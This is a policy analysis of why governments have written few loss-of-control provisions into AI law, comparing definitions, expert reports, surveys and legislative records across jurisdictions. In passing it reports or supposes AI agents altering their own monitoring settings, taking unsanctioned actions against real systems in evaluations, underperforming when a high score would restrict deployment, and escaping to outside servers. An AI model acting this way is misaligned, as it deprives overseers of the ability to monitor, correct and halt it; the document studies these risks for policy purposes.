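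Developers have the models and the staff to do the testing, but they also have an interest in passing. Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded rely on self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent third party. Errors also matter more when a test result has heavier consequences. A false alarm that triggers an extra report is a nuisance, but one that blocks a release could cost a company a great deal of money and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

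Existing texts mostly leave technical decisions open. The instruments in the study name sixteen kinds of test or check, but the great majority of provisions give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. None of the study's 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

### Disagreement over definitions and methods

Stix and colleagues searched AI research and then other safety-critical industries for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use, and found none. They worry about false alarms over minor events and about missed warning signs. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) judge that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU Code defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For models that a developer uses internally, they propose defining loss of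 control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

Some of the disagreement affects what a law would do. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that some researchers treat loss of control as a harm in itself, but more commonly it is seen as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. A drafter who takes the first view would require a report whenever control is lost. SB 53 reflects the second view by making most reports conditional on death or injury.

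A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the definition. A coding agent inside a laboratory changes its own monitoring settings, although its instructions forbid this. Engineers notice two days later and reverse the change, and nobody is hurt.

| Definition or scheme | Is this a loss of control? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, because engineers could not reliably direct the model |
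| International AI Safety Report | No, because engineers regained control |
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (2025) | Yes; the system altered safety constraints without authorisation |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Only if two days was too long to prevent serious harm |
| Stix and colleagues | A "deviation", the mildest of three degrees |
| SB 53 | Not reportable, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |

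The Senate bill's definition is broad enough to include a system that simply behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots do every day. Stix and colleagues reserve their "strict" degree for events such as human extinction, after which no authority would be left to receive a report. Their middle degree, which covers very damaging events that could still be contained, is the most useful for a law, but they warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact.

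The methods for analysing the risk are no more settled. Risk analysts can break a cyberattack into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates, because they have a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of records. Carlucci and colleagues say every stage of this method fails for loss of control. There is no agreed set of steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what a model tends to do are still immature. Fault trees, a traditional safety engineering tool, trace an accident back to the part that failed, but control might be lost gradually while every part works as intended.

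Both papers turn instead to methods that map who controls what in an organisation and what information each controller receives. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly reach different results from the same sources. Barrett and colleagues applied their version to a simple control system, and the method does not yet fully cover groups of agents or self-improving systems. The two papers share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement about which methods suit the problem is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

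This is a good case against writing a pass mark into law today. It is a much weaker explanation for the absence of loss-of-control provisions, because few of them need a pass mark. A clause naming the risk needs only suitable wording. A reporting duty needs a description of the event to be reported, and an assessment duty can leave the method to the developer, as California's does. A shutdown duty could rest on a timed drill in which engineers stop every copy of a model, and they could run such a drill now. In other fields, powers to halt an activity often rest on a general standard, such as serious risk, that officials apply case by case.

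Carlucci and colleagues also found gaps without measuring any model, by reconstructing a generic developer from published safety frameworks. Those frameworks named someone who could widen a model's deployment, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict its use and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may well have such people and not mention them in public. A legislature could still require each developer to name them, and would not need a theory of how models escape to do so.

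Lawmakers have settled for poor measures before. The EU, South Korea and California all rely on the number of computing operations used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The level of acceptable risk is also partly a political choice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that decisions about the risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it lists in British AI safety law is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. Better tests would show ministers how often a model resists shutdown, but ministers would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

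### The United Kingdom as a test

If a lack of expertise had held governments back, the best-equipped ones should have legislated first. The UK began building its expertise in April 2023, when it set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government-backed body of its kind, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Its staff test what frontier models can do, attack their safeguards, and measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times across ten evaluation runs.

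The British state has therefore seen such behaviour at first hand, but the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The Commons committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise that is "not a regulator". The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It wants a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm.

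Governments with less expertise have gone further. California passed SB 53 without a state safety institute, and the office that receives its incident reports mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Illinois copied most of SB 53's wording, which took little technical knowledge. The EU created its AI Office the year it adopted the AI Act and did much of the hiring afterwards. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have no evaluation body, but their pending bills would place some of the most demanding duties in the study on developers. Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues, though, that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

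British ministers' answers to Parliament about powers over AI do not fit the explanation that governments lacked expertise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a copy of the official record. Baroness Lloyd gave the same reason in October 2025 when asked about binding regulatory functions, as Parallel Parliament also records. In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of existential risk. The minister again pointed to rules at the point of use, and then to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. A lack of expertise could still plausibly account for the absence of a pass mark, because people who test models for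 a living know best how unreliable the tests are.

The argument for regulating AI where it is used does not depend on the state of the science. That approach makes sense for a hospital or a bank that buys an AI system, but it does not cover a model that copies itself to another server during training, before anybody has put it to use. Labour's delayed frontier AI bill did not need a threshold, since it was about access to models. Fear of losing investment and American goodwill explains the delay better than a lack of expertise does.

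### Leaving the detail to others

A legislature that lacks expertise can pass a general duty and let others work out the detail. The EU did this with Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, so the European Parliament never had to define loss of control. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led about a thousand participants in drafting the Code and finished in under ten months.

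SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-approved private expert organisations set safety criteria and certify the developers that met them. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries. SB 53 does not provide for such organisations.

Delegation is a good answer to a shortage of expert officials, but it helps less with measurement, because the experts do not have a threshold either. Under the EU Code, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as developers do under SB 53. Under the Code, the AI Office may not hear of a near miss unless the developer decides that the event materially undermines its case for the model's safety. Private verifiers under SB 813 might have been more independent, but two of them could have certified the same company against different criteria.

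Delegation also works only if the statute includes a relevant provision for the delegate to work out in detail. The term "systemic risk" was broad enough for the Code's drafters to include loss of control. South Korea's parliament left the detail of its Framework Act to a decree, but the Act was written in general terms and did not clearly instruct officials to write rules on control. Few other governments have delegated in this way. Of the 101 instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined, six are binding rules made under a statute, of which only the Korean decree belongs to a general AI law.

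If this explanation is right, a legislature would first enact a general duty, or a power to make rules, and name the standards body or institute that will supply the detail. Specific provisions on control would follow as methods matured, and their timing would depend more on advances in measurement than on elections or accidents. Some texts already fit this pattern. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a threshold that nobody has yet set, and the EU is still waiting for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models.

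*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The clause would add legal powers after three years of building expertise, as the lack-of-expertise explanation predicts. But the proposal followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and no new method of measuring control had appeared beforehand. Missing expertise is also less able to explain laws that contain neither a provision on loss of control nor a power to add one, since a legislature needs very little expertise to leave the subject to a later decree.

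## The case that lawmakers doubted the risk

Lawmakers may have left loss of control out of their laws because they did not believe the risk was real, or thought it too remote to need a clause. This explanation differs from a lack of expertise, because a minister who doubts the danger has no use for a better way to measure it and would reject even a finished provision.

Lawmakers who doubted the risk of losing control of AI would still be free to legislate on hacking, biological weapons or biased hiring software, while a wish to spare companies expense would discourage those laws too. Some of the record fits doubt better. President Trump's order of June 2026 covers hacking but not loss of control, and Schwab and colleagues found about twice as many risk-assessment provisions on cyber risk as on loss of control. But the same pattern would appear if lawmakers left out loss of control because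 it is hard to measure, so the pattern weakens the case for competition as the explanation but doesn't prove that lawmakers doubted the risk.

### The sceptics' argument

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the sceptical argument most fully, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and they regard superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In their account, people and organisations keep control of AI, and more and more jobs consist of controlling it. They argue that no firm would let a system take important decisions until it had worked reliably on lesser ones, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at that stage.

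Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research might show whether it is. They compare such risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it was not, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement made today could settle whether nuclear war will happen in the next decade, so an estimate that it has a 10 percent chance is not speculative in this sense.

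The argument implies that governments should first fund research into the risk. It gives lawmakers a reason to reject a shutdown duty or a halt power, but little reason to reject a reporting duty, which would supply the missing evidence. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the essay also targets aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, not laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

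In a later guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two add that people can control AI without first aligning it (making its goals match its developers' intentions). They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. They accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

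Other sceptics object to the attention the subject receives. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", because such a system would face many physical limits. They expect work on present problems to provide several chances to prevent such an extinction. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue that speculation about rogue AI holds back the regulation of harms that AI already causes.

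In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result may not carry over to parliaments, because legislative time is scarcer than the public's capacity for worry. Still, there is little sign that concern about catastrophe has crowded present harms out of legislation, since most AI laws deal with those harms and very few mention loss of control.

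*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, disputes that control without alignment is enough and that governments can set aside a whole class of risks as speculative. Much of the disagreement is about warning time. Waiting for evidence does little harm if dangerous behaviour shows up first in small matters, but if a capable system behaved well until it could resist correction, the evidence would appear only when the damage did.

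### Which premises have been overtaken

Several of the factual claims behind this scepticism have become harder to defend. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described AI agents as unable to sustain the long independent work that a loss of control would require. METR measures this ability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A model that succeeds half the time would not reliably evade human control, but it is no longer safe to assume that models cannot do long tasks.

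Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors might not consider giving money to be against their interests, so this result does not strictly disprove the prediction, but it does make it look much weaker.

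The idea that dangerous systems would fail early tests has a similar problem. According to the 2026 report, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual when researchers told them a high score would restrict their deployment.

The claim that risks arise in deployment has weakened the most. In July 2026, as Platformer reported, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that this was an ordinary failure of containment, which better security would have prevented. Even if they are right, laws that cover only deployment would miss such a case.

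The sceptics' central premise, that nobody has shown current systems capable of a full loss of control, has held up better. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that an uncontrollable system might need, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and they settled differences by majority vote.

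Uuk and colleagues' overall verdict was "weakly plausible". None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would hold in real use, and the two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. This fits poorly with the 2026 report's account of models that recognise tests. Uuk and colleagues call the situational awareness result their most measurement-sensitive, since more generous scoring could turn it positive and stricter scoring makes it strongly negative.

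This gives sceptics little support. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and its label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Most of the weakness comes from poor validity rather than negative findings. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and this might bias the review towards alarm. The researchers also suspect that their sample favours striking positive results, which makes the modest verdict more credible.

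### What scientists told governments

Lawmakers could not easily have missed the disagreement, because it appeared near the top of the scientific report that governments had commissioned. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, and that more than 100 experts contributed.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) recorded broad agreement that known systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their abilities were too limited. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeated this judgement about existing systems but reported that experts disagreed about future ones. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it "likely to occur", and some saw it as "a modest-likelihood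 risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The report described the necessary capabilities as unlikely within several years if progress was slower, but could not rule them out if progress was extremely rapid.

The 2026 edition describes only two groups of experts, those who consider loss of control implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention given its severity. It no longer lists separately the experts who expected it to happen. But its description of current systems changed from no meaningful risk to "early signs of relevant capabilities", which still fall short of what loss of control would take. A legislator comparing the two editions could find reasons to become either more worried or less.

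The 2026 edition also says it is hard to tell when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", but adds that managing it could take substantial preparation in advance. The report makes no policy recommendations, so both cautious and sceptical ministers could cite it.

Gatherings of researchers reached much the same view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted a lack of agreement on how likely loss of control was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, found growing evidence of AI abilities that could undermine control. It still called current abilities insufficient to cause loss of control, but it took that judgement from the February report.

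Surveys have measured the disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

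The survey asked another 661 researchers how likely humans were to suffer the same fate because they could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent. These estimates are higher than those for the broader question, which is illogical because loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. Respondents apparently gave more weight to a danger once the question described it. Across the survey's framings, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

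The choice of respondents matters even more. People who attended a public debate on the subject at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models, nearly all of which named loss of control as the most likely cause. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers are not independent expert opinion.

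A lawmaker who wanted a low estimate could cite 5 percent. That would be an enormous risk in aviation or nuclear power, but the figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and none of the questions were about the milder losses of control that a reporting duty would cover.

### Doubt in the legislative record

Some lawmakers gave doubt as a reason. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI*, judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. The committee wanted the government to monitor these risks without being distracted from opportunities and more immediate risks. Its forecast was about extinction, but a model can escape its developer's control without causing extinction.

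Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, criticised California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to its sponsor. She said the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later worked on the FRONTIER Act, told the *New York Times* in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with lasers for eyes. His remark suggests that members of Congress were familiar with the idea of losing control of AI, even if only from films.

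Brookings, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that policymakers tend to dismiss such concerns as "overblown and speculative". The three examples here are consistent with that claim, but they are too few to establish a tendency.

Elsewhere, the main texts do not mention loss of control. In April 2023 India's IT ministry told the lower house of parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Its reply acknowledged concerns about bias, privacy and transparency, but not loss of control. Canada's draft Act of 2022 defined harm as injury, damage to property or economic loss suffered by an individual, which would probably not cover a model that escapes without hurting anyone identifiable. In February 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, warned the Commons industry committee about AI that surpasses human abilities and urged it to move fast. The bill lapsed before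 the committee finished its work, so the record contains no verdict on his warning.

In November 2024, Australia's Senate committee on adopting AI recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI that would expressly include general-purpose models. Its other recommendations concerned matters such as workers, creative industries and energy. A lack of information does not explain this focus, because Australia had endorsed the Seoul ministers' detailed description of the risk six months earlier. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* also names the Australian who sat on the report's advisory panel.

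British governments mostly acknowledged the risk but gave it lower priority. The March 2023 white paper on AI regulation classed existential risks from artificial general intelligence as high impact but low probability. That August, the Commons science committee included an "existential challenge" among the twelve it said AI governance had to meet. In October, in a speech arguing against rushing to regulate, Rishi Sunak said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He noted that some experts thought this would never happen and that the consequences would be very serious if it did, but told people that it was not something to be "losing sleep over right now".

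Sunak did not deny the danger. He set up an institute to study it and put off legislation, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue for. Silence and postponement are more common in this record than explicit disbelief. The clearest examples of disbelief come from a committee and individual legislators, not from a government explaining why its law lacked a particular clause.

### Reading reasons out of silence

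Lawmakers' silence about loss of control is evidence that they doubted the risk only if doubters are more likely to keep silent than lawmakers with other reasons. A drafter will not mention the risk if they have never heard of it, if they have heard of it and do not care, or if they think it absurd and see no point in saying so. Silence is about equally likely in all three cases, so it barely helps distinguish them.

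The reasons lawmakers give are not always the ones that decide their position. A minister who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may talk about innovation instead, because voicing the doubt can make him look complacent. Lawmakers also sometimes cite doubt about the risk when they have other reasons to oppose a bill. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, and her letter raised the bill's effects on open-source developers as well as its treatment of risk. She may have sincerely believed the risks were hypothetical, but she might have opposed the bill even if she had thought they were real.

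It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether a lawmaker doubted the risk. In a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. The remark could have been disbelief, a misunderstanding or a polite way to change the subject.

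Two years later Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced the bill with the broad definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that it would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such events are. By 2025, then, Blumenthal treated the uncertainty as something for the government to investigate, whatever he had thought in 2023. Stix and colleagues also warn that vague definitions could feed scepticism about the whole subject, and the bill's broad definition could do that.

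The most informative evidence would be a minister's reason for rejecting a specific proposal, such as a reporting duty for loss of control. Doubt would explain the rejection if the minister called the event too improbable, but not if the minister accepted the danger and objected to the cost. The Lords report comes closest to this evidence, but it gives a committee's view, which the government was not bound to share.

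### The same doubts in Brussels

The EU legislated under the same disagreement. It adopted the AI Act in the spring of 2024, when the interim scientific report recorded broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. The Code of Practice, which names the risk, came six months after the 2025 edition of the report, which described three camps of expert opinion. California passed SB 53 two months after that. Expert disagreement therefore did not prevent legislation, and a lawmaker who cites it still has to explain why a small chance of a very large harm does not justify even a duty to report.

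A defender of the doubt explanation can point out that the EU's legislators never voted on a binding clause that named the risk for general-purpose models. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the Code. So the European Parliament may have been as doubtful as the House of Lords, and the risk may have entered the rules because the drafting passed to people who took it seriously. On this view, whether the rules address the risk depends more on how much the doubters control the text than on the average level of doubt in a country.

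If doubt kept the provisions out, events should also change the law more readily than they would under the other explanations. The provisions should follow quickly once evidence of the risk becomes hard to dismiss, without waiting for a new method of measurement or a change in the competition with China. Legislators who gave doubt as their reason should be among the first to change position, and they should cite the new evidence when they do. Laboratory studies may never supply such evidence. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, so incidents outside the laboratory are the likelier trigger.

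## The case that most countries have no frontier developer to regulate

A sixth possible explanation is that most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Even a government that takes loss of control seriously cannot easily inspect a foreign laboratory, license the company or stop a training run, so it regulates what people do with AI inside its borders. Such rules seldom cover loss of control, which would probably begin at the developer.

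Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in a single year, 15 from Chinese companies and three from the EU.

### What a state can do about a model built abroad

Suppose the chip-design agent from the earlier example escaped from a company in San Francisco to rented machines in Zurich. The Swiss authorities could order the data centre to switch the machines off, but only if they knew the copy was there. Without American help, they could not search the company's logs, question its engineers or make the company look for other copies. A Swiss ban on selling the model would not affect the escaped copy, because nobody would be selling it.

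The five kinds of provision depend to different degrees on where the developer is located. Any state can write a naming clause. It can also make assessments and incident reports a condition of selling a model there, since the company only has to send documents. Shutdown duties and halt powers are harder to enforce unless the company has staff or servers in the country, or customers there that it would not want to lose. The lack of a domestic developer therefore explains the absence of shutdown duties and halt powers better than the absence of the other three.

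Rules based on market access have a further weakness in addressing loss of control. The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. A model that a developer trains and uses only internally in California may never come onto that market. California's law, by contrast, covers internal use.

### Who bears the duties

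Schwab and colleagues selected places with no frontier developer, meaning that no company headquartered there had, by outside estimates, trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models but fall below that threshold. The researchers describe the common problem as governing models built elsewhere by companies that a state "cannot license or tax".

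They conclude that duties in these places fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. The binding law supports this well, and South Korea is the main exception outside the EU. Australia's 2024 online safety standard binds suppliers of internet services. One Brazilian resolution governs the courts' use of AI, and another covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

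The pattern is much weaker once guidance and bills are included. Forty-three evaluation provisions apply to deployers and 40 to providers. Only three risk assessment provisions apply to deployers, while 46 percent apply to public authorities. So these governments do address developers, but mostly in nonbinding texts.

Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses of AI and 24 on capabilities, which fits the same pattern. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, but only a fifth of those on capabilities are. A developer can test for a capability before release, whereas the police can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has committed it. A state with no access to the developer's laboratory therefore has a reason to prefer prohibitions on uses.

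But legislatures have other reasons to prefer banning uses of AI over banning capabilities. They nearly always regulate the conduct of people and companies, and criminal law already covered many of the forbidden uses. The United Arab Emirates and Australia have the most capability prohibitions, with ten and six respectively, and neither has a frontier developer. Most importantly, the study leaves out the United States and China, so it cannot show that states with developers write their laws differently.

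### Leicht's argument for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that states without frontier developers should accept that they cannot make the United States or China develop AI differently. Trying to do so, he argues, uses up influence they need for their own interests. He regards the EU's rules as the best attempt so far and calls the safety chapter of its Code of Practice an effective tool. But he doubts that the EU could enforce a rule that became burdensome, because a developer could "quickly enlist the US administration" against it.

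Leicht recommends that these countries prepare for the effects of AI at home by strengthening their defences against misuse and protecting their economies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that countries without their own frontier models by default take on all the risk and capture few of the benefits. He adds in *The Awareness Gap* that the United States can tax AI developers to cushion the damage to jobs, which other countries cannot do as easily.

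Leicht's essay advises governments on what they should do, so it is weak evidence of why they acted as they did. Schwab and colleagues say that the jurisdictions in their sample have already made the change he recommends, but many of the jurisdictions' texts predate his essay, and the researchers leave open whether the governments had his reasons. His agenda would help with loss of control in one respect, since a hospital with good cyber defences is safer against both criminals and runaway models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) expects such defences to need years to catch up, and recommends that middle powers coordinate because they cannot avert a crisis by regulating in advance.

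Even if Leicht is right about influence, his argument mainly counts against rules that would change how a foreign company trains its models. A duty to report an escaped model to the government of a country where it is running would require much less of the developer.

### States with and without developers

The table compares places with frontier developers and places without them, as of December 2026.

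| Place | Frontier developers | Rules on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| California | Home to most of the leading American companies | Binding and in force |
| United States, federal government | Yes | None binding; a reporting duty revoked in 2025 |
| China | Yes | Guidance only |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent | Recommendations only |
| European Union | None above 10^26 operations | Binding duties on systemic risk in general; named in a recital and the voluntary Code |
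| New York and Illinois | The leading companies have their headquarters elsewhere | Binding laws, not yet in effect |
| South Korea | None above 10^26 operations | Binding duties that do not name it |
| Japan | None above 10^26 operations | None |

California fits the explanation, but the two national governments with the most power over frontier developers, those of the United States and China, do not. China's binding rules also focus on services offered to the public, so countries without frontier developers are not the only ones that regulate AI at the point of use. The Chinese government may not need a loss-of-control clause if it can order a company to stop, but then its statutes would be a poor guide to its control over developers.

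Whether the United Kingdom hosts a frontier developer depends on what counts as hosting. Schwab and colleagues go by the location of a developer's headquarters and so treat the country as a non-host, but Google DeepMind's researchers work where British inspectors could visit them. The study includes twelve binding British provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, although Britain has had more opportunity than most countries to regulate a laboratory.

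The EU may fit this explanation even though it legislated without a developer above the Californian threshold. It presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and Mistral could be between the two. The EU may therefore have been regulating a domestic company as well as foreign ones.

New York and Illinois are better evidence that access to a market can be enough to regulate developers based elsewhere. The Illinois text applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, wherever they are headquartered. A foreign government could not easily do the same. The developers have staff and assets all over the United States, so a state can rely on American courts to enforce a judgment against them. The federal government can sue Illinois, but it cannot put tariffs on the state as it can on a foreign country.

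Market size does not predict the laws well either, because a big market makes a law possible but a government also has to want one. Japan has almost ten times as many people as Illinois but no binding rule on general-purpose models. India has even more people and has only guidance on controlling AI systems.

Having no developer may even make a government more willing to regulate, since it has no national champion to protect. The demanding bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile fit this idea, as several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with smaller AI industries may propose more ambitious rules, but say their data cannot settle the question. None of the four bills has passed, so they show that such governments are willing to draft duties but give little evidence of whether they could enforce them.

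Schwab and colleagues give another reason for caution. California's incident reporting has the same gaps they found elsewhere, so they infer that the gaps do not come from having no developer to regulate. The inference rests on one law, but California is where a lack of access to developers is the least plausible excuse.

### Whether one market's rules spread to others

A country without its own rules might still benefit from another's. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to raise product standards in other markets by setting strict ones at home. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a de facto version, in which companies outside the EU choose to follow its rules, from a de jure version, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Only the de jure version would add a loss-of-control provision to another country's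 laws.

European policymakers intended the AI Act as a blueprint for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that they cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass it quickly. Few governments have copied it. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's has since lapsed. CEPA also describes two Peruvian laws that resemble the EU's, but Schwab and colleagues found that Peru has no definition of general-purpose AI and that its only relevant provisions are prohibitions. In Chile, the government's substitute text closely followed the AI Act, and companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings.

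The de facto version depends on whether a developer can obey one country's rules without changing the model elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite two writers who disagree about this. Christoph thinks a developer can usually comply by changing only the documents, but that rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda thinks the EU's Code already requires such changes, which would make it the worldwide minimum for its signatories.

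Both arguments rely on the developer building only one model, and Leicht also thinks it is infeasible to make a wholly separate product for one market. The disagreement is therefore about what a rule requires. A developer can send an assessment or incident report to EU regulators and withhold it from Kenya's. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market can leave it on sale in Brazil. A shutdown duty would spread to other countries much more readily, because a company that had built the means to stop every copy of its model for one government could use them for the others too.

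Timing also limits how far the EU's rules can spread. Christoph thinks they could shape frontier models only if the EU specified them early enough. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (September 2026) says that many of the issues most important to providers remain unclear. Meanwhile, companies follow their own interpretations, and Christoph warns that these become separate systems that are hard to unify later. Leicht adds that using a consumer market to change foreign companies works best the first time, when few politicians are paying attention. A country that tried it now would meet more resistance than the EU did.

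### Relying on another country's law

An outside expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. If developers change their models to comply with the Act, Swiss users get the safer versions without Swiss legislation. The study cites no Swiss government document that gives this reason.

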